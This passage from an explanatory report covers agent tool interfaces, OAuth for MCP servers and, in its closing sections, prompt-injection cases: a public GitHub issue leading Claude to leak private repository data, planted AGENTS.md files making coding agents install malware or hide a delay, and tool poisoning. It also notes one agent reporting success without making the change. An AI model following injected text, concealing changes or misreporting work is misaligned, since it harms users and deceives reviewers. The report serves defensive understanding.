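Shi and colleagues then changed the scaffolding so that, when a call failed, the model first chose an action and then rewrote only the notation. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three environments under both interfaces.

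The study shows that the form of a tool description can affect results even when the available operations are identical. It is less useful for choosing between `gh` and an MCP server in practice, because the experiment used invented commands that the models had never seen in training. The models could also run only one command per turn, with no pipes, scripts or `--help`, which removes most of what makes a shell useful.

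The models are another reason for caution. Four of the six were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, and the other two were lighter models from DeepSeek and Google. On ALFWorld, the smallest model failed about 30% of its attempts, compared with 2 to 4% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's scores in the two notations always differed by less than four points, and it used 2 to 6% fewer tokens with MCP. Frontier agents probably resemble it more than they resemble Qwen3-14B, but nobody has published the same test with them.

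### Making a large catalogue cheaper

The most direct remedy is to stop sending tool descriptions the agent doesn't need. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) describe a setup in which the model sees only two tools, one for looking up an operation and one for calling it. They estimate that this takes about 170 tokens, compared with 55,000 for a server with 80 tools.

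Hermes works this way. In the test by Alier Forment and colleagues, it sent seven schemas per request, including such a pair, while the four other scaffoldings that support MCP sent all 44 of the server's schemas plus their own. The median completed MCP run used 70,836 tokens in Hermes and 216,986 in the others, about three times as many. The researchers note that Hermes differs from the rest in other ways, and that they had no second scaffolding of this type. This confound is serious, because Hermes also used fewer tokens than most of them when no MCP server was connected.

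Looking up tool descriptions takes extra turns. In the illustrative job above, dropping the catalogue saves 200,000 tokens over 20 turns. But if lookups add five turns, and each adds 2,000 tokens of history like any other turn, the agent sends 220,000 more tokens, which outweighs the saving. On-demand loading therefore works best when the agent needs only a few tools from a large catalogue, or when the model can fetch several descriptions at once.

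Tool search is a version of this for catalogues too large to list. The model describes the task, and a search program returns the closest matches. Li and colleagues built one into Alibaba Cloud's gateway that ranks tools by meaning and wording. With thousands of tools to search, the right ones were among the top 15 results 98% of the time. The search cut token use by a factor of 23.8 and the time for choosing a tool by a factor of 8.9. When the search misses, the model has to search again or use the wrong tool. Users' vocabulary was a particular problem, and rewriting their requests with rules drawn from the company's terminology raised accuracy from 80.8% to 99.7%.

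Checkly reports that Claude Code now uses tool search, which keeps only the names of MCP tools in the context window and loads a full description when the model needs it. In Smithery's own comparison of interfaces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used tool search, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 did not support it.

Checkly ran the same browser shopping task three times with Playwright's MCP server and three times with its command-line tool. The MCP sessions ended with 48,000 to 50,000 tokens in the context window, and the command-line sessions with 45,000 to 48,000. Besides tool search, another change was in how Playwright's MCP server returns pages. It used to return the whole page after every click, but now saves the page to a file and returns a link, so the agent reads it only when it has to. Three runs of one task with each tool are limited evidence, but they suggest that token counts from 2025 may no longer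 apply to these two tools.

The model can also write a program that calls the tools. For a question like the one about milestones, it might write:

```python
issues = github.list_issues(milestone="v2", state="closed")
days = [(i.closed_at - i.created_at).days for i in issues]
print(sum(days) / len(days))
```

The program handles the long list of issues, and only the average enters the context window. The agent can also do in one turn what might otherwise take a dozen calls. This gives MCP much of the benefit that pipes and scripts give the command line.

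Anthropic proposed the approach in *Code execution with MCP* in November 2025, with an example task in which token use fell from 150,000 to 2,000. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has a similar system called Code Mode. Fathima reports that it covers 2,500 API operations in about 1,000 tokens instead of 244,000, counting only the descriptions. Both companies chose their own examples, and neither figure measures whether agents complete more tasks.

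Code written by a model can contain mistakes, or instructions the model picked up from a stranger's text, so somebody has to provide a sandbox that limits the program's access to files, networks and credentials. Approval also becomes harder, because a person can judge a single request to close an issue more easily than a script that closes every issue matching a condition. An application that connected to MCP to avoid running a shell may end up running something close to one.

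### When each interface makes sense

The command line is the better default for an agent that already has a shell, works for one person and uses a program the model knows well. It is especially good for jobs that search or summarise a lot of data. An unfamiliar in-house tool also needs a skill, but a short one may be enough. In Arize's test, a 341-line skill worked better than a 2,187-line one.

For a fixed job that runs many times a day, the scaffolding is worth considering before the interface. Alier Forment and colleagues recommend a small scaffolding that the team controls, because a general assistant loads all its tools in every run. Their figures support this for the GitHub task, where pi and Tau completed all eight runs of the main experiment. In the repetitions, Tau once opened a pull request and reported success without making the change, so a cheap scaffolding's work still needs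 an independent check.

An MCP server makes more sense when its tools closely match the job, as with opening a pull request, or when the service has no command-line tool. Fathima gives the personnel systems Workday and BambooHR as examples of such services. MCP also has an advantage when an agent serves many people, because each of them can authorise it separately. But developers should check what the server can do, since many of the ServiceNow failures came from missing tools. Checkly offers both interfaces for different jobs, with a command-line tool that sets up monitoring from a project's files and an MCP server that inspects the live account.

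Agents with a shell can use both command-line tools and MCP servers, as Claude Code and Cursor do. Products without a shell, such as most phone apps, usually need a remote MCP server. Arize points out that even on a computer, the average user of a chat assistant won't install a command-line tool and create an access token by hand. For these products, the tool catalogue's cost of a few cents per job is rarely the deciding factor, and tool search can reduce it.

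## How does a service know whom the agent is acting for?

A tool call by itself doesn't identify anyone. Alpic's *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users* points out that this is fine for looking up a train timetable but useless for showing customers their own orders. The service learns whom the agent is acting for from the credential sent with the request, and some credentials reveal much less than others.

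### Pasted keys

The simplest credential is one the user copies by hand. An API key is a long string that a service issues for an account. A personal access token works the same way but belongs to one person, and often has scopes and an expiry date. Arcade's conference slides, *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, list three steps for using a key, which are to copy it from the service's website, store it in an environment variable, and send it in a header. They list six steps for OAuth, and the extra steps are a large part of why pasted keys remain popular. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 29% relied on fixed keys or access tokens and 30% on OAuth, while the rest required no credential.

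Suppose octocat, the GitHub user from the earlier examples, gives the agent a personal access token. A log that records only the account might then read:

```
14:02  octocat  read issue 1347
14:03  octocat  pushed to branch fix-1347
14:05  octocat  opened pull request 1348
```

Octocat may have read the issue personally and left the rest to the agent, but the entries for both look the same. If a branch disappears overnight, somebody has to search the agent's records to find out whether the agent deleted it.

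Shared keys also make it hard to stop the agent. If octocat's scripts use the same key, revoking it also breaks the scripts. Giving each agent its own key solves this, and lets a service that logs keys attribute each request to a specific agent. However, users have to create the keys and keep them separate, and anyone who copies a key can still impersonate the agent.

The number of keys grows when a whole company uses a service. Bil Harmer, Supabase's head of information security, says in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that customers who wanted to use Supabase through Claude once had to either be an owner of the organisation's account or give the whole team personal access tokens.

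### Logging in from the command line

`gh auth login` gets an access token without making the user copy a key. By default, `gh` displays a short one-time code. The user opens GitHub in a browser, logs in, types the code and approves the request. Meanwhile, `gh` checks with GitHub every few seconds and receives the token once the user has approved. The user enters their password only on GitHub's own page. Some other command-line tools open the login page themselves and wait for the browser to return to `localhost`, an address for the user's own computer.

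GitHub can now identify the account as octocat's and has a record that octocat approved an application called GitHub CLI. Octocat can withdraw that approval without changing the password. But the agent and octocat both run `gh`, so GitHub still can't distinguish the agent's commands from octocat's, and withdrawing the approval logs out both.

Local MCP servers have the same limitation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers communicating over standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, as command-line tools do. Its OAuth rules are for servers that clients reach over HTTP.

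### OAuth for a remote MCP server

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that OAuth is a set of tools rather than a single procedure. The standard itself contains a warning that it would probably produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". MCP therefore specifies which parts of OAuth to use.

The flow involves the user, the client inside the user's application, the MCP server, and an authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues access tokens. Suppose octocat connects a phone app to a code host's MCP server for the first time:

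1. The client sends a request with no access token. The MCP server refuses it with status code 401, and the refusal tells the client where to find more information and which scope it needs.
2. The client fetches a metadata document from that address. This document names the authorisation server, whose own metadata gives the addresses for logging in and obtaining access tokens.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server with a client ID. How it gets one changed in 2026, as described below.
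4. The client opens the authorisation server's login page in the browser. The request includes the client ID, the scopes, the MCP server it wants to use, and a redirect address to which the browser should return.
5. Octocat logs in and sees a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it wants, and approves.
6. The authorisation server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorisation code, which works once and for a short time.
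7. The client exchanges the code for an access token by contacting the authorisation server directly. It may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
8. The client repeats its original request, this time with the access token.

With invented scope names, the refusal in step 1 looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="METADATA-ADDRESS",
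                         scope="issues:read"
```

Some access tokens are random strings that the server has to look up. Others contain signed data, which might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "AUTHORISATION-SERVER",
  "sub": "octocat",
  "client_id": "PHONE-APP",
  "aud": "MCP-SERVER",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer (the authorisation server), `sub` is the user, `aud` is the audience (the server the access token is valid for), and the last field is the expiry time.

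The code host can now distinguish octocat's own visits from the phone app's requests, and octocat can disconnect the app without losing anything else. But the access token doesn't identify the conversation or the task. If octocat runs two agents in the same app, the code host can't tell their requests apart. The `clientInfo` field that MCP clients send with each request isn't a reliable way to distinguish them, because the client fills it in and nobody verifies it.

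### Asking for permissions as the agent needs them

The access token above lets the agent read issues but not open a pull request. If the agent tries to open one, the server should respond with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope, such as `pulls:write`. The client then repeats the consent process, requesting its old scopes along with the new one, because otherwise it could lose permission to read issues.

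The user grants write access only when the agent needs it, which follows the rule of least privilege. But because the client keeps adding scopes, an agent that has done several jobs may still hold the permissions for all of them while doing the next. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata, as the specification provides. This works well only if the server's developer has kept the list short. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against publishing every possible scope and notes that people abandon consent screens that ask for too much.

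Scopes also don't replace the service's ordinary permission checks. An access token with `pulls:write` should not let octocat's agent write to a repository that octocat can't write to.

### What the checks prevent

The authorisation code passes through the browser, where another program may intercept it. A method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless on its own. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret *v* and sends only its hash:

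*c* = SHA-256(*v*)

The authorisation server stores *c* with the code. In step 7 the client has to send *v*, which the server hashes and compares with *c*. There is no practical way to compute *v* from *c*, so a thief with the code and *c* still can't get an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) tells clients to abandon the login if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

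An attacker can also try to divert the code by sending octocat a genuine login link with a changed redirect address. The authorisation server must therefore check that the address exactly matches one registered for the client. Alternatively, the attacker can log in with their own account and get octocat's client to accept the resulting code, after which octocat's agent might save private files to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the client includes a random value called `state` in the login request and rejects any response that doesn't return it.

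The audience check stops tokens stolen from one service from working at another. Suppose a company's code server and calendar server use the same authorisation server, and someone breaks into the calendar server. The intruder can collect the access tokens that clients send there. If the code server accepts any token the authorisation server has signed, the intruder can use these tokens to read the company's code. If it checks `aud`, it rejects them because they were issued for the calendar server. MCP has required this check since June 2025, but according to WorkOS (2026), many servers still omit it.

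### Why a server must not pass an access token on

The MCP server often has to call another API to do its work. To do so, it must act as an OAuth client itself and obtain a separate access token for that API. MCP forbids it from forwarding the client's access token.

If the API accepts the client's access token, the client can call the API directly and bypass any request limits or monitoring on the MCP server. When the MCP server forwards the client's token, the API may log the server's requests under a different identity. A thief could also use a stolen token to extract data through a server that forwards it without checking it.

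The rule means that many connections involve two OAuth flows, one between the client and the MCP server and another between the MCP server and the service behind it. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 worked this way. Each additional flow gives developers more chances to make mistakes. In twelve cases, the server used PKCE in the first flow but not in the second.

### How a shared proxy becomes a confused deputy

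A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. An MCP server can become one when it acts as a proxy, connecting many clients to another company's API under a single client ID.

The attack depends on the other company's authorisation server remembering consent. After octocat approves the proxy once, that server stores a cookie in octocat's browser and skips the consent screen next time. The attack then runs as follows:

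1. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving a redirect address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends octocat a link that starts a login for this client.
3. Octocat clicks, and the proxy forwards the browser to the other company's authorisation server under its usual client ID.
4. That server finds the cookie, shows no consent screen, and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
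6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the API through the proxy as octocat.

The other company's server followed its rules, because octocat had approved the proxy. Only the proxy could tell the two clients apart, and octocat had never approved the attacker's. A proxy must therefore show its own consent screen for each new client before forwarding the user, and the screen must include the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address.

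The problem can also arise more simply, without a forged link. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation for later tool calls regardless of who is calling, so after one person logs in, the next caller gets the same access.

### What changed in July 2026

MCP launched in 2024 without an authorisation framework, and every revision since has changed the rules (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The July 2026 revision made three main changes.

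The first is issuer validation, which stops an attack called a mix-up. Suppose a client uses two authorisation servers, one honest and one run by an attacker. The client starts a login with the attacker's server, but the attacker arranges for octocat to log in at the honest one. The client then sends the honest server's code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the secret *v* along with the code. Under the new rule, the client records the expected issuer before opening the browser. If the response contains an `iss` value, the client must compare it with that record and stop if they differ. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include `iss`, and the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves it out. The maintainers expect to make `iss` compulsory in a later revision.

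The second change ties a client's stored credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. If an MCP server switches to another authorisation server, the client can't reuse the old credentials there and may have to register again. This keeps a client from sending one company's credentials to another.

The third change is in how clients identify themselves. Most OAuth services expect a developer to register an application in advance, but any MCP client may connect to any MCP server, and nobody can register every pair. MCP previously handled this with dynamic client registration, in which a client sends its details to the authorisation server and immediately receives a client ID. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes two drawbacks of this approach. The server has to store an ever-growing number of registrations, and it has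 to trust whatever information clients provide about themselves.

The July revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client ID metadata documents, which Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, had proposed a year earlier. The client's developer publishes a short file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID:

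```json
{
  "client_id": "ADDRESS-OF-THIS-FILE",
  "client_name": "My Phone App",
  "redirect_uris": ["ADDRESS-IN-THE-APP"]
}
```

The authorisation server fetches the file, confirms that the `client_id` matches the file's address and accepts only the redirect addresses listed in the file. An impostor can't simply register under a famous name with its own redirect address, because only the owner of a website can publish files there.

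A metadata document shows which website published a client's details, but not whether the client is trustworthy. It also doesn't prevent impersonation of programs on the user's own computer, which commonly use `localhost` as their redirect address. A malicious program can give a well-known client's ID, listen on `localhost` and collect the authorisation code. The user sees the familiar name on the consent screen and has little reason to refuse. The specification calls for authorisation servers to show the redirect hostname and an extra warning for `localhost`, but these help only if the user reads them.

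### How far deployed servers have caught up

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or weaken it, and 72 did not show users the redirect address. Some servers had flaws that together allowed a full account takeover. One, for managing documents and projects, let an attacker choose the redirect address and didn't require PKCE, so an attacker who got a user to click a link and approve the request could take over the user's account.

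The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any redirect address. This is partly because dynamic registration is designed to let unknown clients register. An attacker still has to persuade a user to approve the login, but the flaw accounts for seven of the nine entries the researchers obtained in the public CVE list of security vulnerabilities. It is a good reason to use metadata documents.

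The researchers tested only servers that allowed dynamic registration and had to exclude 316 that were behind strict company access controls and probably better protected, so their results don't describe MCP servers in general. They also did the work before the July revision. Arcade's slides give lower failure rates for individual requirements: 22% of servers fail to return the 401 status, 24% omit the header that should come with it, and 67% don't provide the metadata document a client needs for discovery.

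Some large services updated quickly. GitHub reworked its login flow for the July revision and kept older clients working, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But backward compatibility also lets a server keep running old authorisation code without its users noticing.

### When the employer gives consent

An employee whose agent uses ten services may have to click through ten consent screens. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, leaves the decision to the employer. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed it for companies that already use an identity provider, a system such as Okta through which employees log in to all their work applications. It works like this:

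1. The employee logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for permission to use, say, Atlassian's MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues an identity assertion, a signed statement that names the employee, the application and Atlassian's authorisation server.
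4. Atlassian's authorisation server checks the assertion and exchanges it for an ordinary access token.

The employee never sees a consent screen for Atlassian. Atlassian still applies its own rules in the last step and can grant fewer scopes than the application requested.

The exchange is safe only if the service checks the assertion carefully, and Anthropic gives developers a list of nine checks. The service must verify the signature, confirm that the assertion is meant for it and for this application, and accept each assertion only once. It must also compare the issuer's entire address with the one the customer registered. Anthropic can sign assertions for companies that don't use an identity provider for this, and its issuer addresses for different customers differ only at the end. A service that compared only the beginning would let one company's employees into another's data.

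Central control makes it easier to remove someone's access. With pasted keys, an administrator has to find every key a departing employee created. With the extension, the administrator removes the employee from the identity provider, which then stops issuing assertions for them. Access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, so if tokens last an hour, the employee's agent can keep its access for up to an hour. Short lifetimes are practical because the application can renew tokens without prompting the user. Central control also lets companies stop employees from connecting personal accounts to a work tool.

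Employees lose their say in which applications can use their accounts, and they no longer see the screen that would have told them an application was getting access. Model Context Protocol calls individual consent ideal for consumer applications but a source of friction and security gaps in companies. For a code repository or a sales database, the employer has the better claim to decide. A work mailbox is a harder case, because it may contain messages about an employee's health or a complaint about a manager, and an administrator can connect an agent to it without the employee noticing. An administrator's mistake also affects everyone at once. Anthropic quotes an IT engineer who describes setting up 2,000 employees this way.

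The extension controls who may connect an application to a service and with what scopes. It doesn't check what the agent does afterwards, as InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* notes. It works only if the application, the identity provider and the service all support it. At launch, Claude worked with one identity provider, Okta, and seven services.

### When the user is away

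Suppose octocat wants an agent in the cloud to fix new issues every night, when nobody is there to click "approve". The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026 says that MCP authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", and that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

A refresh token lets the agent keep working overnight without asking octocat for approval again, but the agent then holds a credential that may last for months. Enterprise-Managed Authorization can also work overnight, because the application gets new assertions without involving the user. In both cases the service receives an access token for octocat and cannot determine whether octocat is watching the agent.

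OAuth also has a mode called client credentials, in which a program logs in as itself, without any user. The night agent could have its own account, and the logs would show which changes it made. But the service would apply the agent's permissions instead of octocat's. For an agent that serves several people, this causes the same problems as a shared `gh` login.

Sub-agents make this harder. The night agent might hand the sorting of new issues to a second agent that only needs to read them. The easiest way to give the second agent access is to share the night agent's own token, but that token also allows it to change code.

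### Proposals for agent identity and delegation

The roadmap's first step is to give the agent an identity separate from the user's. In workload identity federation, the cloud platform that runs the agent issues a short-lived, signed statement identifying the running program. The service trusts the platform's signature, so nobody has to store a key for the agent.

Token exchange, an existing OAuth extension, can combine that identity with the user's. The night agent presents its access token to the authorisation server and requests a weaker one for the sub-agent. The result might contain:

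```json
{
  "sub": "octocat",
  "aud": "MCP-SERVER",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "sorting-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "night-agent"}
  }
}
```

The `act` field names the agent now acting, and the `act` nested inside it names the agent that handed over the work. A service that records these fields can show that the sorting agent read an issue for octocat at the night agent's request. The authorisation server can also limit authority at each step by granting only scopes the parent has and an expiry no later than the parent's. Token exchange doesn't require these limits, so they depend on the server's policy.

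The method is easiest to use when one authorisation server knows all the agents. If a company's agent hires another company's agent, which calls a third company's service, there may be no server that can check the whole chain. Zhou and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, considers repeated delegation and narrowing scopes along the way to be unsolved problems.

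A third proposal, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), is designed to stop attackers from using stolen access tokens. Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it. With DPoP, the client creates a public and a private key, and the authorisation server ties the access token to the public key. The client then signs a small proof with the private key for every request, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without that key. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker manipulates the agent itself, because the agent's client will still sign the requests.

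Before MCP's maintainers took up the problem, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposed a more complete system. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with credentials for agents. One credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent within certain limits. The service can check all three, and an investigator can later follow the chain back to a person. The paper also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules, which could be narrower than scopes. For example, octocat wants the agent to fix issue 1347, but the nearest scope may allow it to write to every repository. The translation can be wrong, so somebody would still have to check the resulting rules.

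Their design needs services, authorisation servers and agent developers to agree on the new credentials, and that work is still under way. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the MCP specification even after the July changes. MCP's maintainers are forming a working group on agent identity, which will coordinate with two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), one that maintains OAuth and another, called WIMSE, that works on identities for programs. Several of the relevant specifications are still IETF drafts, including those for client metadata documents and the identity assertion used by employers. Parecki and Smith (2026) published the latest draft of the first, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, in July.

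In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST (2026)). It has also been publishing a series of articles on agents. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, Booth (2026) gave principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These articles are guidance, and no service has to follow them.

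The MCP roadmap describes its plans as current thinking, not commitments. Until services support something better, a developer who runs an agent overnight can at least give the agent its own account or key, limit its access to the repositories it works on, and record which person requested each job.

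## What can go wrong when the agent reads text from strangers?

An agent with a valid access token from a correctly run OAuth login can still end up doing what a stranger wants. The service can check whose token it received and what the token permits, but not why the agent made the request. If the text of an issue leads the model to open a private file, the request carries octocat's own token and passes both checks.

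This is called prompt injection. An attacker only needs a way to put text where an agent will read it, not a stolen password or a bug in the service.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to how models receive input. The scaffolding joins octocat's request, the tool descriptions and the body of the issue into one sequence of tokens. It marks which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give tool results less authority. But the marks are also part of the text, and a model trained to follow them can still fail to do so.

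Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Websites used to paste a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command into a name field could change what the database did. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

Deciding what should go on each side would also be hard. A stranger might write in an issue, "The total is wrong when the basket is empty, please add a check," and the agent is supposed to act on that request. An agent that ignored every request in an issue could never fix any issues. The agent therefore has to judge which requests are part of its job, and an attacker will try to make a harmful request look like one of them.

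Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the maker's problem.

### The agent as a confused deputy

A stranger can file an issue in octocat's public repository but can't read octocat's private ones. Octocat's agent can do both. If text in the issue gets the agent to fetch a private file, the stranger has used the agent's authority to do something GitHub wouldn't have let the stranger do directly. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the shared proxy in the previous section. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that researchers had documented confused-deputy attacks on tool-using models before MCP existed.

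The proxy can protect itself by checking which client sent each request. An agent can't do this, because the model produces the tool call after reading both octocat's instruction and the stranger's text, and nothing in the call shows which of them caused it.

### Willison's three ingredients

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
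- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

Taking away any one of these three ingredients prevents the theft. The third, a way to send data out, is the hardest to recognise because almost any outgoing request can carry data. An agent can leak a password by loading an image whose address contains it, or by showing the user a link to click. A mail tool alone can supply all three ingredients, since the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send replies. Willison imagines a message containing instructions for the assistant to forward password-reset emails to a stranger and delete the originals.

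Researchers demonstrated data leaks of this type in more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's iOS app. According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. This fix works when one company controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

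The three ingredients describe only theft. An agent without private data can still delete a branch or add a security hole to a program if it follows instructions in a stranger's text.

### How a public issue exposed private repositories

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with several private repositories and one public one, which contained a simple Pacman game. The attack ran as follows:

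1. An attacker filed an issue in the public repository. Its text asked for information about the repository's author.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues through the MCP server, and the attacker's text entered its context window.
4. The agent followed the text and read the user's private repositories.
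5. It opened a pull request in the public repository containing what it had found, where anyone could read it.

The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so nobody was harmed.

Every component worked as intended. GitHub lets anyone file an issue in a public repository, and the server returned the issues the agent requested. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see private information because the server uses the user's account. Invariant Labs says the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a patch.

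The agent didn't need read access to the private repositories to look at issues in a public one. GitHub would have refused the requests in step 4 if the agent had used a fine-grained access token limited to the Pacman repository. An older classic token with the `public_repo` scope instead of `repo` would have had the same effect. Withholding write permission would have blocked the pull request, but the private data would still have reached the context window, and any other connected tool could have sent it out.

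Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A narrow access token is less help to someone whose agent regularly works in both public and private repositories. For these users, the company proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. It sells software that enforces such rules, but the idea doesn't depend on its product. The rule prevents the agent from carrying private data into a public repository, but it also prevents the agent from copying a legitimate fix between two of octocat's projects. It doesn't stop text in an issue from leading the agent to write bad code in the repository where it is already working.

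GitHub (2025) added a filter in August that scans MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. It presents the filter partly as a defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can use a public issue to trick an agent into pasting a credential into a tool call. The filter would probably have let the Pacman pull request through, though, because a salary and a plan to emigrate don't look like credentials.

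### Planted instruction files

Coding agents also read some text that the scaffolding deliberately treats as instructions. Many look in their starting folder for a file called `AGENTS.md`, which developers use to tell the agent how to build and test a project. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German report, Claude Code has its own `CLAUDE.md` file and since September has read `AGENTS.md` when `CLAUDE.md` is missing.

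In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package, before any of the package's code ran. Someone had started the agent in the Downloads folder, and it was following an `AGENTS.md` file there. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a 13-kilobyte file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as a set-up step near the end.

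The agent trusted the file because of its location. That is reasonable in a project folder, where the user has chosen the contents, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, and can choose the file's name and contents. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* points out that operating systems require approval before a downloaded program runs. Text files get no such check because, until recently, they couldn't do anything.

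The researchers ran the real file in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. VPNLab.io reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of the company's attempts. The researchers also reproduced the attack with Claude Code.

Forever Security's researchers showed that a web page could plant one of these files, but nobody knows how the one they found on one customer's machine got there. The company's claim that attackers are dropping the files "from the web" therefore goes further than its evidence. About half of its customers had run an agent in the Downloads folder, so the exposure seems common, but the company sells monitoring for agents and is the only source for its figures.

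The company also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows `AGENTS.md` is working as designed. But a scaffolding could be designed to ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or to show them to the user first. Users can avoid this route by starting agents only in project folders.

Software that is already on the machine can plant an instruction file too. NVIDIA showed this with a tampered code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an `AGENTS.md` file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and not to mention the delay in the pull request's summary. OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised library. That is largely true, because such a library can do damage without an agent. But a reviewer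 who would be suspicious of a new library may still accept a pull request from the team's own agent.

### What happened to Binance's AI tool

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement. One of Binance's internal AI tools played a part in the theft, but published accounts do not establish that the hackers used prompt injection.

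*Binance*, a Reuters story published by the Jerusalem Post in November, summarises the exchange's initial report. In June, an employee on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance found this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned about team members' roles. In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job downloaded malicious code after a fake interview. On 20 October, the attacker used that engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool" to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, the attacker used one of those systems and the other developer's stolen credentials to start the theft.

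Reuters does not explain how the attacker used the AI tool. The attacker may have put text where the tool would read it. But someone who controls an employee's computer may also be able to open the tool under that employee's login and ask it for things directly, in which case the tool would have accepted requests from an account that was authorised to make them. Better resistance to injected text would do little against the second method, while narrower permissions for the tool could help with both.

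Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The rest of the attack relied on familiar methods that Segal said didn't require a model, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. But Segal was commenting from outside the investigation, and one sentence in Binance's account isn't enough to establish how much the tool contributed. The attacker might have reached the two developers without it.

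### Tool poisoning

The attacker's text in the GitHub case came back as the result of a tool call, but in tool poisoning it is in the tool's description. The model reads that description as soon as the client fetches the server's catalogue, before the model calls any tool.

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025 with a tool that looked to the user like a calculator for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to first read a private file on the user's computer and pass its contents as an extra argument, which sent them to the server.

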